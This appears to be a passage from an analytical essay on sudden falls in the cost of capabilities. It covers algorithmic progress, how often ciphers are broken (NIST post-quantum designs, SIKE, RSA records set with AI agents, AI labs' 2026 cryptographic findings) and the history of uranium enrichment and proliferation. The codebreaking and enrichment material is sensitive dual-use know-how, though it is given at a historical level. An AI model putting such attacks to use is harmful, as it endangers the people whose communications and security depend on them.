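These examples leave out algorithm families that have not yet had such an improvement, so they are a poor guide to how long improvements take. A constant chance of 1.55% a year implies an average wait of about 65 years for a cubic algorithm to become quadratic. Even this estimate may be misleading, because some families cannot improve any further.

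Sorting is one problem with a known limit on how efficient an algorithm can be. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orders, and each comparison of two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method based on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) of them, which grows as *n* log *n*, and existing algorithms already achieve this. Liu looked for such limits in all 113 families and found that 64% already had an algorithm with the best possible growth and another 15% were close. Only four families could still improve exponentially. Some of these limits depend on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe.

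This may explain why progress has slowed. The share of families that improved fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. If only 36% to 43% of families still had room to improve in the 2010s, then between 16% and 19% of those did improve. The 16% figure allows for families that reached their limit during the decade. This rough calculation suggests that large reductions in the computation needed have become rarer partly because there is less left to discover, and that problems with room to improve still do so at a considerable rate.

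AI may raise that rate. *Colombo* (2026) describes an automated research system that looks for faster optimisation algorithms. It also looks for problems hard enough to prove that no faster algorithm exists, a limit that would apply to any system, however capable.

### Speed in practice

An earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), found much smoother progress. It compiled performance records in logical satisfiability problems, the games of chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were generally 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, and the algorithmic improvements tended to be small and fairly steady from year to year.

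Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether any combination of true and false values can meet a list of logical conditions. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by about 19% a year on average, or threefold in five years. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and roughly half of the gain came from hardware.

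Some steady trends were fast enough to pass the tenfold threshold. The algorithms for the production-planning model roughly doubled in speed every year, both before and after 1997. At that pace they become 32 times faster in five years, so even the 43,000-fold improvement that impressed the President's advisers looks more like the result of steady progress than of a single discovery.

Grace's averages also conceal jumps. One satisfiability problem took over 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 1996, at least a 300,000-fold improvement. Another still hadn't been solved within the time limit in 2001. The researcher who compiled these times chose problems to showcase fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware was used, so the times are weak evidence of how common such jumps are. In chess, nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in one jump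 in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared.

The two studies' results differ largely because they measure different things. A worst-case bound changes only when someone proves a better one, so it improves in steps. Practical programs combine many techniques, and programmers can improve each one a little every year. Averaging over many problems smooths progress further, because a jump on one problem barely changes the average.

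Each measure also misses some sharp drops in the computation a problem takes. Satisfiability programs became far faster on many real problems while their worst case stayed exponential, so Sherry and Thompson's method would record no improvement. Conversely, a 1990 method for multiplying matrices has better worst-case growth than its predecessors, but Sherry and Thompson know of no program that uses it, because its overhead is so large. An attacker usually needs to solve one particular problem, so neither the worst case nor the average is quite the right measure.

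### Limits of the survey

Textbook authors may prefer problems with clever solutions, which would make improvements look more common than they are. It helps that the survey used books from every decade since the 1960s, because some problems were chosen before most of the progress on them. An earlier version of the survey divided its problems into 128 families instead of 113 and found similar results. In that version, 13% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, and 17%, 30% and 45% improved faster than hardware at the three problem sizes. But it also used 57 textbooks chosen in the same way, so the similar results cannot rule out a bias in what textbooks cover.

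Sherry and Thompson ignored constant factors, so they treated an algorithm taking 4*n* steps as equal to one taking *n*. To check whether this was safe, they reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and found improvements of nearly the same size. Constant factors could matter more in the other 35%, since the most complicated algorithms are also the hardest to reconstruct.

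A more serious omission for ciphers is that any move from one exponential algorithm to another counts as no improvement in the yearly rates, because large problems stay impossible either way, though smaller ones may become solvable. For *n* = 40 items, cutting the steps from 2^(2*n*) to 2^*n* reduces the time from 38 million years to 18 minutes at a billion steps a second.

The survey also excludes algorithms that give approximate answers. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied these in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, using an expanded list of 118 problems, and found that only about a fifth had benefited, though the gains could be very large. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest. Such a gain is a cost collapse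 only if an approximate answer is good enough for the capability in question, as it may be for planning delivery routes but is not for finding a decryption key.

Computing takes memory as well as time. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that in nearly 80% of the 118 algorithm families, no later algorithm had reduced how fast memory needs grow with input size. In 17% of families, the fastest algorithm isn't the one that needs the least memory, so a small group may lack the memory to run it.

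Finally, almost all the problems are harmless. The list in Algorithm Wiki's *Algorithm Families* includes sorting, line drawing and making change, and only a few entries concern cryptography. People want sorting to be fast, but cipher designers look for problems that resist every known shortcut. The computation needed to break a cipher in use could therefore be less likely to fall sharply than the computation needed to solve a textbook problem with the same room for improvement.

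## How often ciphers are broken

Cryptographers have often broken new ciphers. By late 2023 they had broken nearly half of the designs in one large competition and had run many of the attacks on ordinary computers. The ciphers in everyday use have held up much better, although AI companies reported weaknesses in some of them in December 2026.

Even a good cipher can in principle be broken, because an attacker can try every key, the secret number that unlocks a message. AES-128, a US government standard, has 2^128 possible keys. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. But nobody has proved that no quicker way exists. People trust the cipher because many experts have looked for one and failed, so its security rests on an estimate of how much computing an attack would take.

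Breaking a cipher means finding an attack that takes much less computation than its designers expected. A break is therefore usually a sharp drop in the computation needed for a fixed capability, and its date is published. Public competitions also provide complete lists of candidates, including those that nobody has broken. Cryptographers express the work an attack requires as a power of two, so adding ten to the exponent multiplies the work by about a thousand. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish 2^43 steps in about two and a half hours.

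### The 69 designs of 2017

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key ciphers that protect most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but replacing ciphers takes many years, so in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit "post-quantum" designs that would resist such a machine. On 21 December 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions from 260 people. Most were for encryption and the rest for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message.

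*Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) tracks how many of the 69 designs had been attacked. The count was eight by the end of 2017, ten days after NIST posted the designs, 22 by the end of 2018, and 30 by the end of 2019. It includes both designs that were somewhat weaker than claimed and designs that were useless.

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein 2023) applies a stricter test. NIST had required every design to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimated would take 2^143 elementary logic operations to break. Bernstein counts a design as broken if a published attack takes less computation than breaking AES-128 and defeats the kind of security the designers promised. He judges each design by its original 2017 version, with the smallest settings its designers proposed, and ignores software mistakes. If it is unclear how much computation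 an attack takes, he counts the design as unbroken, so he warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those NIST posted in 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken at the end of round 1, in January 2019 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST selected for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Attackers broke 21 designs during round 1, the first 13 months of public review, and 12 more in the nearly five years that followed, so no single yearly rate fits the whole period. Bernstein had estimated from the 15 candidates in the earlier competition that produced AES that a new cipher has about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within a year. With so few candidates, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, but the estimate is close to the 30% of the 2017 designs that were broken in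 round 1.

Many of the early breaks probably reflect designers' mistakes more than new discoveries. If an expert can break a cipher within days of seeing it, the cipher was never as strong as its designers thought. The 48 designs that survived round 1 are a better guide to how often a discovery makes a cipher easy to break after experts have examined it. A quarter of them failed within five years, which is still far higher than the rate for the textbook problems in Sherry and Thompson's survey.

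NIST's list of designs broken in round 1 leaves out three that Bernstein includes. Without them, the total is 30 of 69, or 43%. The most doubtful of the three is EMBLEM, which falls short of AES-128 by a factor of 128, though that estimate is uncertain. EMBLEM also has the smallest shortfall of the 33 broken designs, so all 33 attacks need less than a tenth of the computation NIST required.

### Did NIST choose badly?

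The designs that NIST selected for round 2 have failed more often than the group it chose from. NIST kept 28 of the 48 surviving designs, including ten of the 12 that attackers later broke but only 18 of the 36 that are still unbroken. Bernstein calculates that a random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly, whatever the underlying failure rate. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs and that these may be weaker. Alternatively, attackers may concentrate on the designs NIST selects.

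The 1% figure assumes that the designs failed independently, and Bernstein himself warns that they did not. One paper broke four related designs, and another broke two that NIST had already merged. NIST had selected all of these designs. If each group counts as one design, six of the 24 that NIST selected have failed, compared with two of the 20 it dropped. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

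Bernstein also has a stake in the argument, since he co-designed several of the submissions and has sued to obtain NIST's records. His counts are easy to check, but they are weak evidence that NIST chose worse than chance, and better evidence that a year of expert review is not enough to identify which ciphers will stay unbroken.

Seven papers or sets of papers account for all 12 of the later breaks, because one discovery often defeats several designs that depend on the same mathematics. Seven is therefore the right count for estimating how often discoveries occur, and 12 is the right count for estimating how likely a particular cipher is to fail.

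### Cheap breaks and theoretical ones

A cipher that takes 2^100 steps to break instead of 2^143 has failed NIST's test, but nobody can carry out the attack. Readers can use Bernstein's tables to separate such cases from the breaks that matter in practice. For 20 of the 33 broken designs, researchers either demonstrated an attack or described one that takes about as long as ordinary decryption. One attack recovered a secret from the cipher Edon-K in less than a minute. Another broke the signature scheme Rainbow in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

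The other 13 breaks are estimates, ranging from 2^35 to 2^121 steps. Three would take fewer than 2^44 steps, or at most a few hours on one computer. The remaining ten would take at least 2^64 steps, or almost 600 years on a computer performing a billion steps a second, and most are far beyond what anyone could carry out. So about 23 of the 69 designs, or one in three, could be broken on an ordinary computer by someone who knew how. Among the 48 designs that survived round 1, six could be broken this way, or one in eight.

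Counting only these cheap breaks also removes most of the difference between the designs NIST selected and the ones it dropped. Four of the 28 it selected (14%) have been broken this way, compared with two of the 20 it dropped (10%).

The encryption scheme SIKE is the clearest example of a cipher broken late and with little computing. It survived more than four years of public review, and in 2022 NIST selected it for a fourth round. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks. One attack broke SIKE's smaller version in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and other researchers soon broke a larger version in 11 seconds. If the smaller version had been as strong as NIST required, and the core performed a billion operations a second, the computation needed to break it fell by roughly 31 factors of ten at once, compared with the seven or eight needed for Bostrom's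 imaginary bomb.

SIKE also shows that a cipher can become easy to break with little warning. The estimated difficulty of breaking it fell from impossible to trivial in one summer, rather than gradually over several years, so a forecaster who extrapolated from earlier attacks would have missed it. The consequences were small because SIKE was still a candidate, and few people depended on it. Competitions are held partly to find weak ciphers before they are widely used.

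The computation needed for other attacks has fallen a long way without helping attackers at all. Many post-quantum designs depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Bernstein and Lange list successive algorithms for a central lattice problem, with running times of roughly 2^(*cN*), where *N* is the number of dimensions. Researchers reduced *c* from 0.415 in 2008 to 0.292 in 2015. For 400 dimensions, ignoring smaller terms, that cuts the work from 2^166 steps to 2^117, a factor of more than 100 trillion and far above the tenfold threshold for a cost collapse. But a billion computers each performing a billion steps a second would need about five billion years to finish.

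The estimates are also very rough. The designers of Kyber, a lattice cipher that NIST later made a standard, estimated that attacking its smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations. The upper figure is about a billion times the lower one, and NIST's requirement of 2^143 falls between them. NIST argued that the attack is harder than the number of operations alone would indicate, because it also requires moving data in and out of memory. Bernstein objects that NIST never clearly defined how to calculate this added difficulty. He counts Kyber as unbroken because the matter remains unsettled.

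When Bernstein finished his count in 2023, nobody had broken any of the first four designs that NIST chose as standards. This is reassuring, but four is a small sample, and even if half of such designs would eventually fail, all four would survive one time in 16. Bernstein also points out that any selection looks perfect on the day it is made, because nobody selects a cipher that is already publicly broken.

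### The cost of attacking RSA

RSA, which dates from 1977, is a much older target than any of these designs. Anyone who can factor a very large number into its two secret primes can break it, and the work increases with the length of the number in bits. For the best published method on ordinary computers, the work of factoring a number *n* grows roughly as

e^(1.92 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

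This formula has kept nearly the same form since the early 1990s. It implies that a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and that a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one.

The public record for factoring an RSA number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with the company's model, Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

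These records came from engineering and hardware, not from a new mathematical idea. Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, so the largest published attack grew about sevenfold in six years. That figure doesn't show how far the cost fell, because a record also depends on how much computing someone is willing to pay for. To show that the cost had collapsed, someone would have to factor another 829-bit number for a tenth of what it cost in 2020.

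The larger change may be that breaking keys now takes less skilled labour. Adapting factoring software to a different kind of processor used to be a job for specialists, and AI agents now do much of it. Weis thinks many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Few of these are small actors, but an organisation's ability to mount such an attack now depends less on employing the right experts.

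Ideas have had a larger effect on the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå published one estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (2019). Qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer, and "noisy" ones make frequent errors. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) reduced the number needed at least twentyfold. Both estimates use the same basic assumptions about the hardware, so the reduction comes from better arithmetic and better ways of correcting errors.

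A twentyfold fall in six years is equivalent to a twelvefold fall in five, which is just enough for a cost collapse. But the smaller machine would run for up to a week instead of eight hours. The total amount of quantum computing therefore hardly changed, from 160 million qubit-hours in the first estimate to as many as 168 million in the second. The saving still matters because it lowers the minimum anyone would have to spend, and a smaller quantum computer can't do the same job by running longer unless the method allows it. Atomic bombs, by contrast, did not lower the minimum anyone had to spend on an explosion.

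### Discoveries that stayed secret

All these dates and counts come from published work, but intelligence agencies also look for ways to break ciphers and rarely announce what they find. The best-known case is differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers that the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published around 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design an earlier US standard called DES at IBM, revealed in 1994 that his team had known about the method in 1974. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had known about it then too. IBM had strengthened DES against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reason secret.

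The public date was therefore about 16 years late. If agencies still keep discoveries secret for that long, the public record in 2026 could be missing anything they found after 2010. A count of published breaks is a minimum, and one or two governments may already be able to break some ciphers that appear unbroken with little effort.

Small groups can't use a method they don't know about, so the publication date is the right one for measuring how soon they could use it, but not for measuring how often discoveries occur or how much time defenders have. DES already resisted differential cryptanalysis when the method became public, but designers outside IBM and the NSA had spent the previous 16 years building ciphers without knowing about it.

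### The announcements of late 2026

AI companies now face the same choice about what to publish. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms. The weaknesses posed no threat to systems in use, according to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*. By November there were rumours that an AI laboratory had broken RSA.

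On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on the work of an unreleased model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standard versions of two of the 69 designs from 2017. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had seen the results in advance. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel estimated the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions. That is far above 2^143, so Bernstein's count doesn't change. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but nobody knows whether they can improve it enough to matter.

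Two days later, US agencies including the NSA gave a more serious warning. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers, but did not identify any cipher as broken. Experts quoted on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) still saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

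On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed part of the story, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. On 8 December, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November.

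If that report is right, the discovery matters more for a base rate than another failed candidate would. Cryptographers invented elliptic curve cryptography in the 1980s, and it has been widely used since the early 2000s. Bernstein's cohort shows how often new designs fail in their first six years, but it contains no evidence about ciphers that have survived for four decades. A base rate that counts this discovery would also have to count the years in which RSA, AES and other old ciphers held up.

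Without a published method, outsiders also can't tell whether this is a cost collapse. An attack might now cost a tenth as much as before or a trillionth, and it might or might not run on a laptop. The companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat suggests that the attack is still expensive or incomplete. But both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, which suggests they don't expect this to last. An executive order from June 2026 had given US agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

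A fast response matters more for ciphers than for most capabilities, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them after a break. A new cipher protects only messages sent after people adopt it. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, Sabin (2026) reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are already recording messages to read later.

Using two ciphers together gives some protection if one is unexpectedly broken. If each has a 25% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 6%. The review panel recommends combining ciphers based on different mathematics for this reason. About 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older cipher, which is typically based on elliptic curves. A practical attack on elliptic curves would then leave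 ML-KEM as the only protection.

Secrecy may also protect a discovery for much less time than it did in the 1970s. Academics took about 16 years to publish what IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis. OpenAI apparently needed a month or two to match Anthropic's result, although knowing that there was something to find may have helped. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), prompted by the December announcements, measures how soon models that anyone can download catch up with the best commercial ones. If they catch up within months, someone outside the leading companies could rediscover the weakness before most organisations have replaced their ciphers.

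Experts disagree about how many more weaknesses AI will find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it would be a miracle if every existing system survived attacks by the new generation of AI mathematicians. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review panel, said some of the rumours were exaggerated and others wrong, but he wants governments to pay for the most capable models to try to break ciphers. Neither view rests on a count of successful and failed attacks, because companies have announced their successes without listing their failures. The panel has asked them to report which attacks they tried, which systems held up, and how much computing and research effort they spent on each, according to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). With those figures, researchers could calculate how often a serious attempt by an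 AI system breaks a cipher that people use.

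## Uranium enrichment: the gas centrifuge and the laser

Building a nuclear weapon requires material that is very hard to produce, whereas anyone with a computer can run a published attack on a weak cipher. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Most reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons need far more. During the Second World War, enrichment took enormous factories. In the 1950s the gas centrifuge made it possible in a much smaller plant, which brought it within reach of many more countries. Since the 1970s experts have worried that lasers would do the same, but so far they haven't.

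### Why enrichment was the bottleneck

In the mid-1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether another country could develop a bomb without secret information. It hired two young physicists who had no access to such information, and they produced a credible design. The US government has withheld the experiment's conclusions about how practicable the design was. Fissile material was a much bigger obstacle than knowledge. The historian William Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, called access to this material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

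A steep fall in the cost of one step makes a weapons project much cheaper only if that step accounts for a large share of the total. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project costs $100 million, including $80 million for enrichment and $5 million for design. If design becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $95.5 million. If enrichment does instead, the total falls to $28 million, which is still less than a fourfold reduction because the other $20 million hasn't changed.

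### From failure to secrecy

Scientists in the United States and Western Europe realised in the 1930s and 1940s that centrifuges might enrich uranium. The Manhattan Project tried them, but its trial machines kept breaking down, and the US Army ended its support in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. The project turned to gaseous diffusion, which was very expensive but more reliable. Nazi Germany's scientists also worked on centrifuges during the war but failed to produce a bomb.

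In the Soviet Union, two captured scientists, Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, began to solve the problems that the Americans had failed to solve. By the early 1950s the Soviet programme had an efficient and durable centrifuge. Zippe returned to the West in 1956 and continued his research. According to Burr (2015), US intelligence took notice of him, and he then brought the Soviet advances to the United States through his work on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

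American officials had tried to stop centrifuge technology from spreading even before they thought it was much use for weapons. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges, and openly asked to buy three machines from a German company. The machines were so weak that they would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. The State Department objected anyway, and the Allied authorities, who still controlled such sales, refused permission. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation had ended, and by 1960 a State Department expert considered them slightly obsolete.

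In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the government, reported that it would not be too difficult to build a small secret centrifuge plant that could supply material for a few weapons. It estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could produce weapons material in about five years, an intermediate one such as Brazil in about six and a half, and a non-industrial one such as Egypt in about eight, with help from an industrial country. The technology was still unfinished, and Union Carbide knew of nobody who had successfully run even two centrifuges together.

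The United States asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research, and by early 1961 all four governments had agreed. Few of the people involved expected this to work for long. British experts pointed out that enough research was already public for other countries to build inefficient centrifuges. John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought that controlling the secrets might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The talks also drew attention to the technology. Details leaked to the press, and in October 1960 the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

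About 15 years later, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a company set up by the British, Dutch and German governments. Pakistan still had to buy equipment through secret networks and learn how to make it work. Khan's organisation later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The secrecy agreement may have delayed the spread of the technology, but it didn't prevent it.

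### How much smaller plants became

Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts of electricity, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands of megawatts for a gaseous diffusion plant, which is at least fifty times as much. The diffusion plant would produce more enriched uranium, so the saving per kilogram is smaller than this suggests. But total power is the right comparison for a country that wants only a few bombs and would otherwise have to build a huge plant.

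*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former science adviser at the State Department. According to Kemp, the early American enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would supply one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

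By Ord's estimate, the whole American bomb programme cost about $30 billion in similar money, 1,500 times as much as Kemp's plant. That total also covered several bombs, plutonium production and mistakes that later programmes could avoid. But even if enriching uranium for one bomb a year had needed only 1% of it, $300 million, Kemp's plant would cost one-fifteenth as much. The centrifuge therefore very probably passes the tenfold threshold for a cost collapse, and it also lowered the minimum that anyone had to spend.

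Other estimates of the cost of acquiring the technology are much higher than $20 million. The policy analyst James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, thinks a country would need at least a few hundred million dollars to develop enrichment on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs and parts. The former CIA director George Tenet suggested that $100 million was enough to become a nuclear power. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes Tenet's figure and disputes it, giving Iraq as a counterexample.

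| Source of figure | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp | A small centrifuge plant | As little as $20 million |
| Tenet | A nuclear weapon | $100 million |
| Acton | Developing enrichment technology | At least a few hundred million dollars |
| Iraq's programme in the 1980s | No weapons-grade uranium | About $1 billion |

These figures are more consistent than they seem, because Kemp's is the price of a plant for people who already know how to build one, while Acton's includes the cost of learning. A newcomer may therefore spend most of the money on failed attempts, training and organisation. A discovery that makes the plant itself cheaper doesn't remove those costs.

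### The three dates

The United States was the first to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, by 1945. The Soviet Union had a practical centrifuge by the early 1950s, so enrichment became much cheaper less than ten years after it was first demonstrated. Most of the world learned of the advance later, and the gap from 1945 to the Union Carbide report is 15 years. As with the codebreaking method that IBM and the NSA kept secret, the lag depends on which date one uses.

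Smaller states took longer to benefit. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that technology had once been a barrier but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, 10 to 30 years after 1960. He explained that the necessary engineering and manufacturing tools were state of the art in the 1950s and became ordinary as industry advanced. The centrifuge was therefore a sudden discovery followed by a steady decline in the difficulty of using it. Someone who watched only for discoveries would have missed that decline, which determined when most countries could use the centrifuge.

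The third date, first use by a small actor, is still blank. Smaller states took advantage of the fall in cost, but the public record contains no case of a non-state group enriching uranium to weapons grade, more than 65 years after Union Carbide's warning. Money alone doesn't explain this, since a group with $20 million could in theory pay for Kemp's plant. The group would also need uranium, specialised staff, a site and years of work without being caught. We can't tell from the absence of cases which of these matters most, or how many groups wanted to try.

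### Can export controls stop a determined state?

Governments have tried to stop the spread of enrichment mainly by restricting sales of equipment and materials. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that this can no longer work. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. His team examined 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

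More than a dozen of the countries on Kemp's list developed centrifuges independently, and he found that today's controls would not have stopped past programmes. Secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. If a country can make what it needs and hide the work, export bans have little effect. Kemp would rather reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb, by easing the security threats that countries face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status. He points out that most countries able to enrich uranium, such as Italy and Sweden, have never built weapons.

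Hymans doubts that the technology has become so easy to use. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he compares every country that has seriously tried to build nuclear weapons. Seven began before 1970, and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average; six failed; and Iran's outcome was still uncertain when he wrote. If the starting date made no difference, the chance of all seven early projects being among the ten successes would be only about 1%.

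His explanation is management. Nuclear projects depend on many skilled people who cooperate, think creatively and report problems honestly. Leaders who rule by fear, or who promote people for loyalty, destroy these habits. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but told him one, and was given 45 days. The rushed machine broke on its first test. Iraq spent about $1 billion over ten years and still had no weapons-grade uranium by the Gulf War of 1991. China was much poorer, but the general in charge of its project protected his scientists from political interference, and China tested a bomb after nine years.

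Libya is a clearer test of whether equipment is enough. It bought a complete kit for an industrial centrifuge plant from Khan's network, but after it gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. A US presidential commission concluded that a state able to buy the parts can't necessarily "put them together and make them work".

Hymans also considers other explanations for the slowdown. International controls were weak until the 1990s, but projects had begun to slow about twenty years earlier. Military attacks have a mixed record, and he argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 pushed Saddam Hussein into a serious weapons programme. Lack of money doesn't explain the slowdown either, because the countries that failed had higher average incomes when they started than those that succeeded.

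But his figures don't show that enrichment is still as hard as it was. They cover whole weapons projects, some of which used plutonium, and the kind of country that tries has changed. The early projects were mostly in industrialised countries with capable governments. After 1970 most such countries chose not to build weapons, so badly run states made up a larger share of those still trying. The success rate could therefore have fallen even if enrichment had become much easier. Kemp's list includes Sweden and Italy because they developed centrifuges, but Hymans' list leaves them out because they never committed to building a bomb.

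The two also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Kemp says that running a research programme is still "a hard part", and that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He accepts that export controls can make such problems worse. They mainly disagree about which countries will want nuclear weapons in future. That matters because controls will probably do little to stop a well-run state, while each extra obstacle may delay a badly run one by years.

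Actual enrichment programmes partly support both of them. Acton counted 14 countries with enrichment plants in the mid-2010s, although about 110 could make at least some of the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea were among the 14, and all three used technology taken from Urenco. Iran and North Korea have the kind of management that Hymans criticises, so bad management doesn't always prevent enrichment, though it does seem to slow it down. Iran worked for 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20%, which is below weapons grade.

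Forecasts based on technology alone have overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. Later estimates moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but Hymans counted only ten countries that had ever built a bomb by 2012. These forecasters may have been right about how hard the technology was but wrong about how many countries would want a bomb, or how well they would run their projects.

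Hymans thinks the same evidence should make people very sceptical that terrorists could build a bomb themselves. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on the experience of states. A small group might avoid the waste and rivalry of a dictator's bureaucracy, but it would lack a state's territory, laboratories and legal protection. Many of the skills a programme needs are also hard to learn from documents.

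### The laser that was supposed to come next

Lasers can also enrich uranium, and people have hoped for decades that they would do it more cheaply than centrifuges. A laser plant could be smaller and use less electricity, which would also make it easier to hide. If the technology also became cheap and simple to develop, more countries might be able to acquire it.

The US laser programme began in about 1972. USEC, the company then responsible for it, abandoned it in 1999, by which time it had cost more than $2 billion. USEC also had a partnership with Silex Systems, an Australian company with its own laser process, but decided in 2003 that the Silex process was too expensive to commercialise and went back to centrifuges. General Electric acquired the rights to the process in 2006. Its joint venture with Hitachi applied in 2009 for permission to build a plant and received a licence from the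 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in September 2012. More than three years later, the venture still hadn't decided whether to build.

Acton is more concerned by how little anyone did to assess the risk than by the delay. The NRC considered how well the company protected its secrets but left the wider question of proliferation to the rest of the government, which ignored it. The only detailed assessment by anyone who knew the process came from the company that wanted to build the plant. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. If lasers had made enrichment drastically cheaper at that point, the US government would have licensed the technology without estimating the danger.

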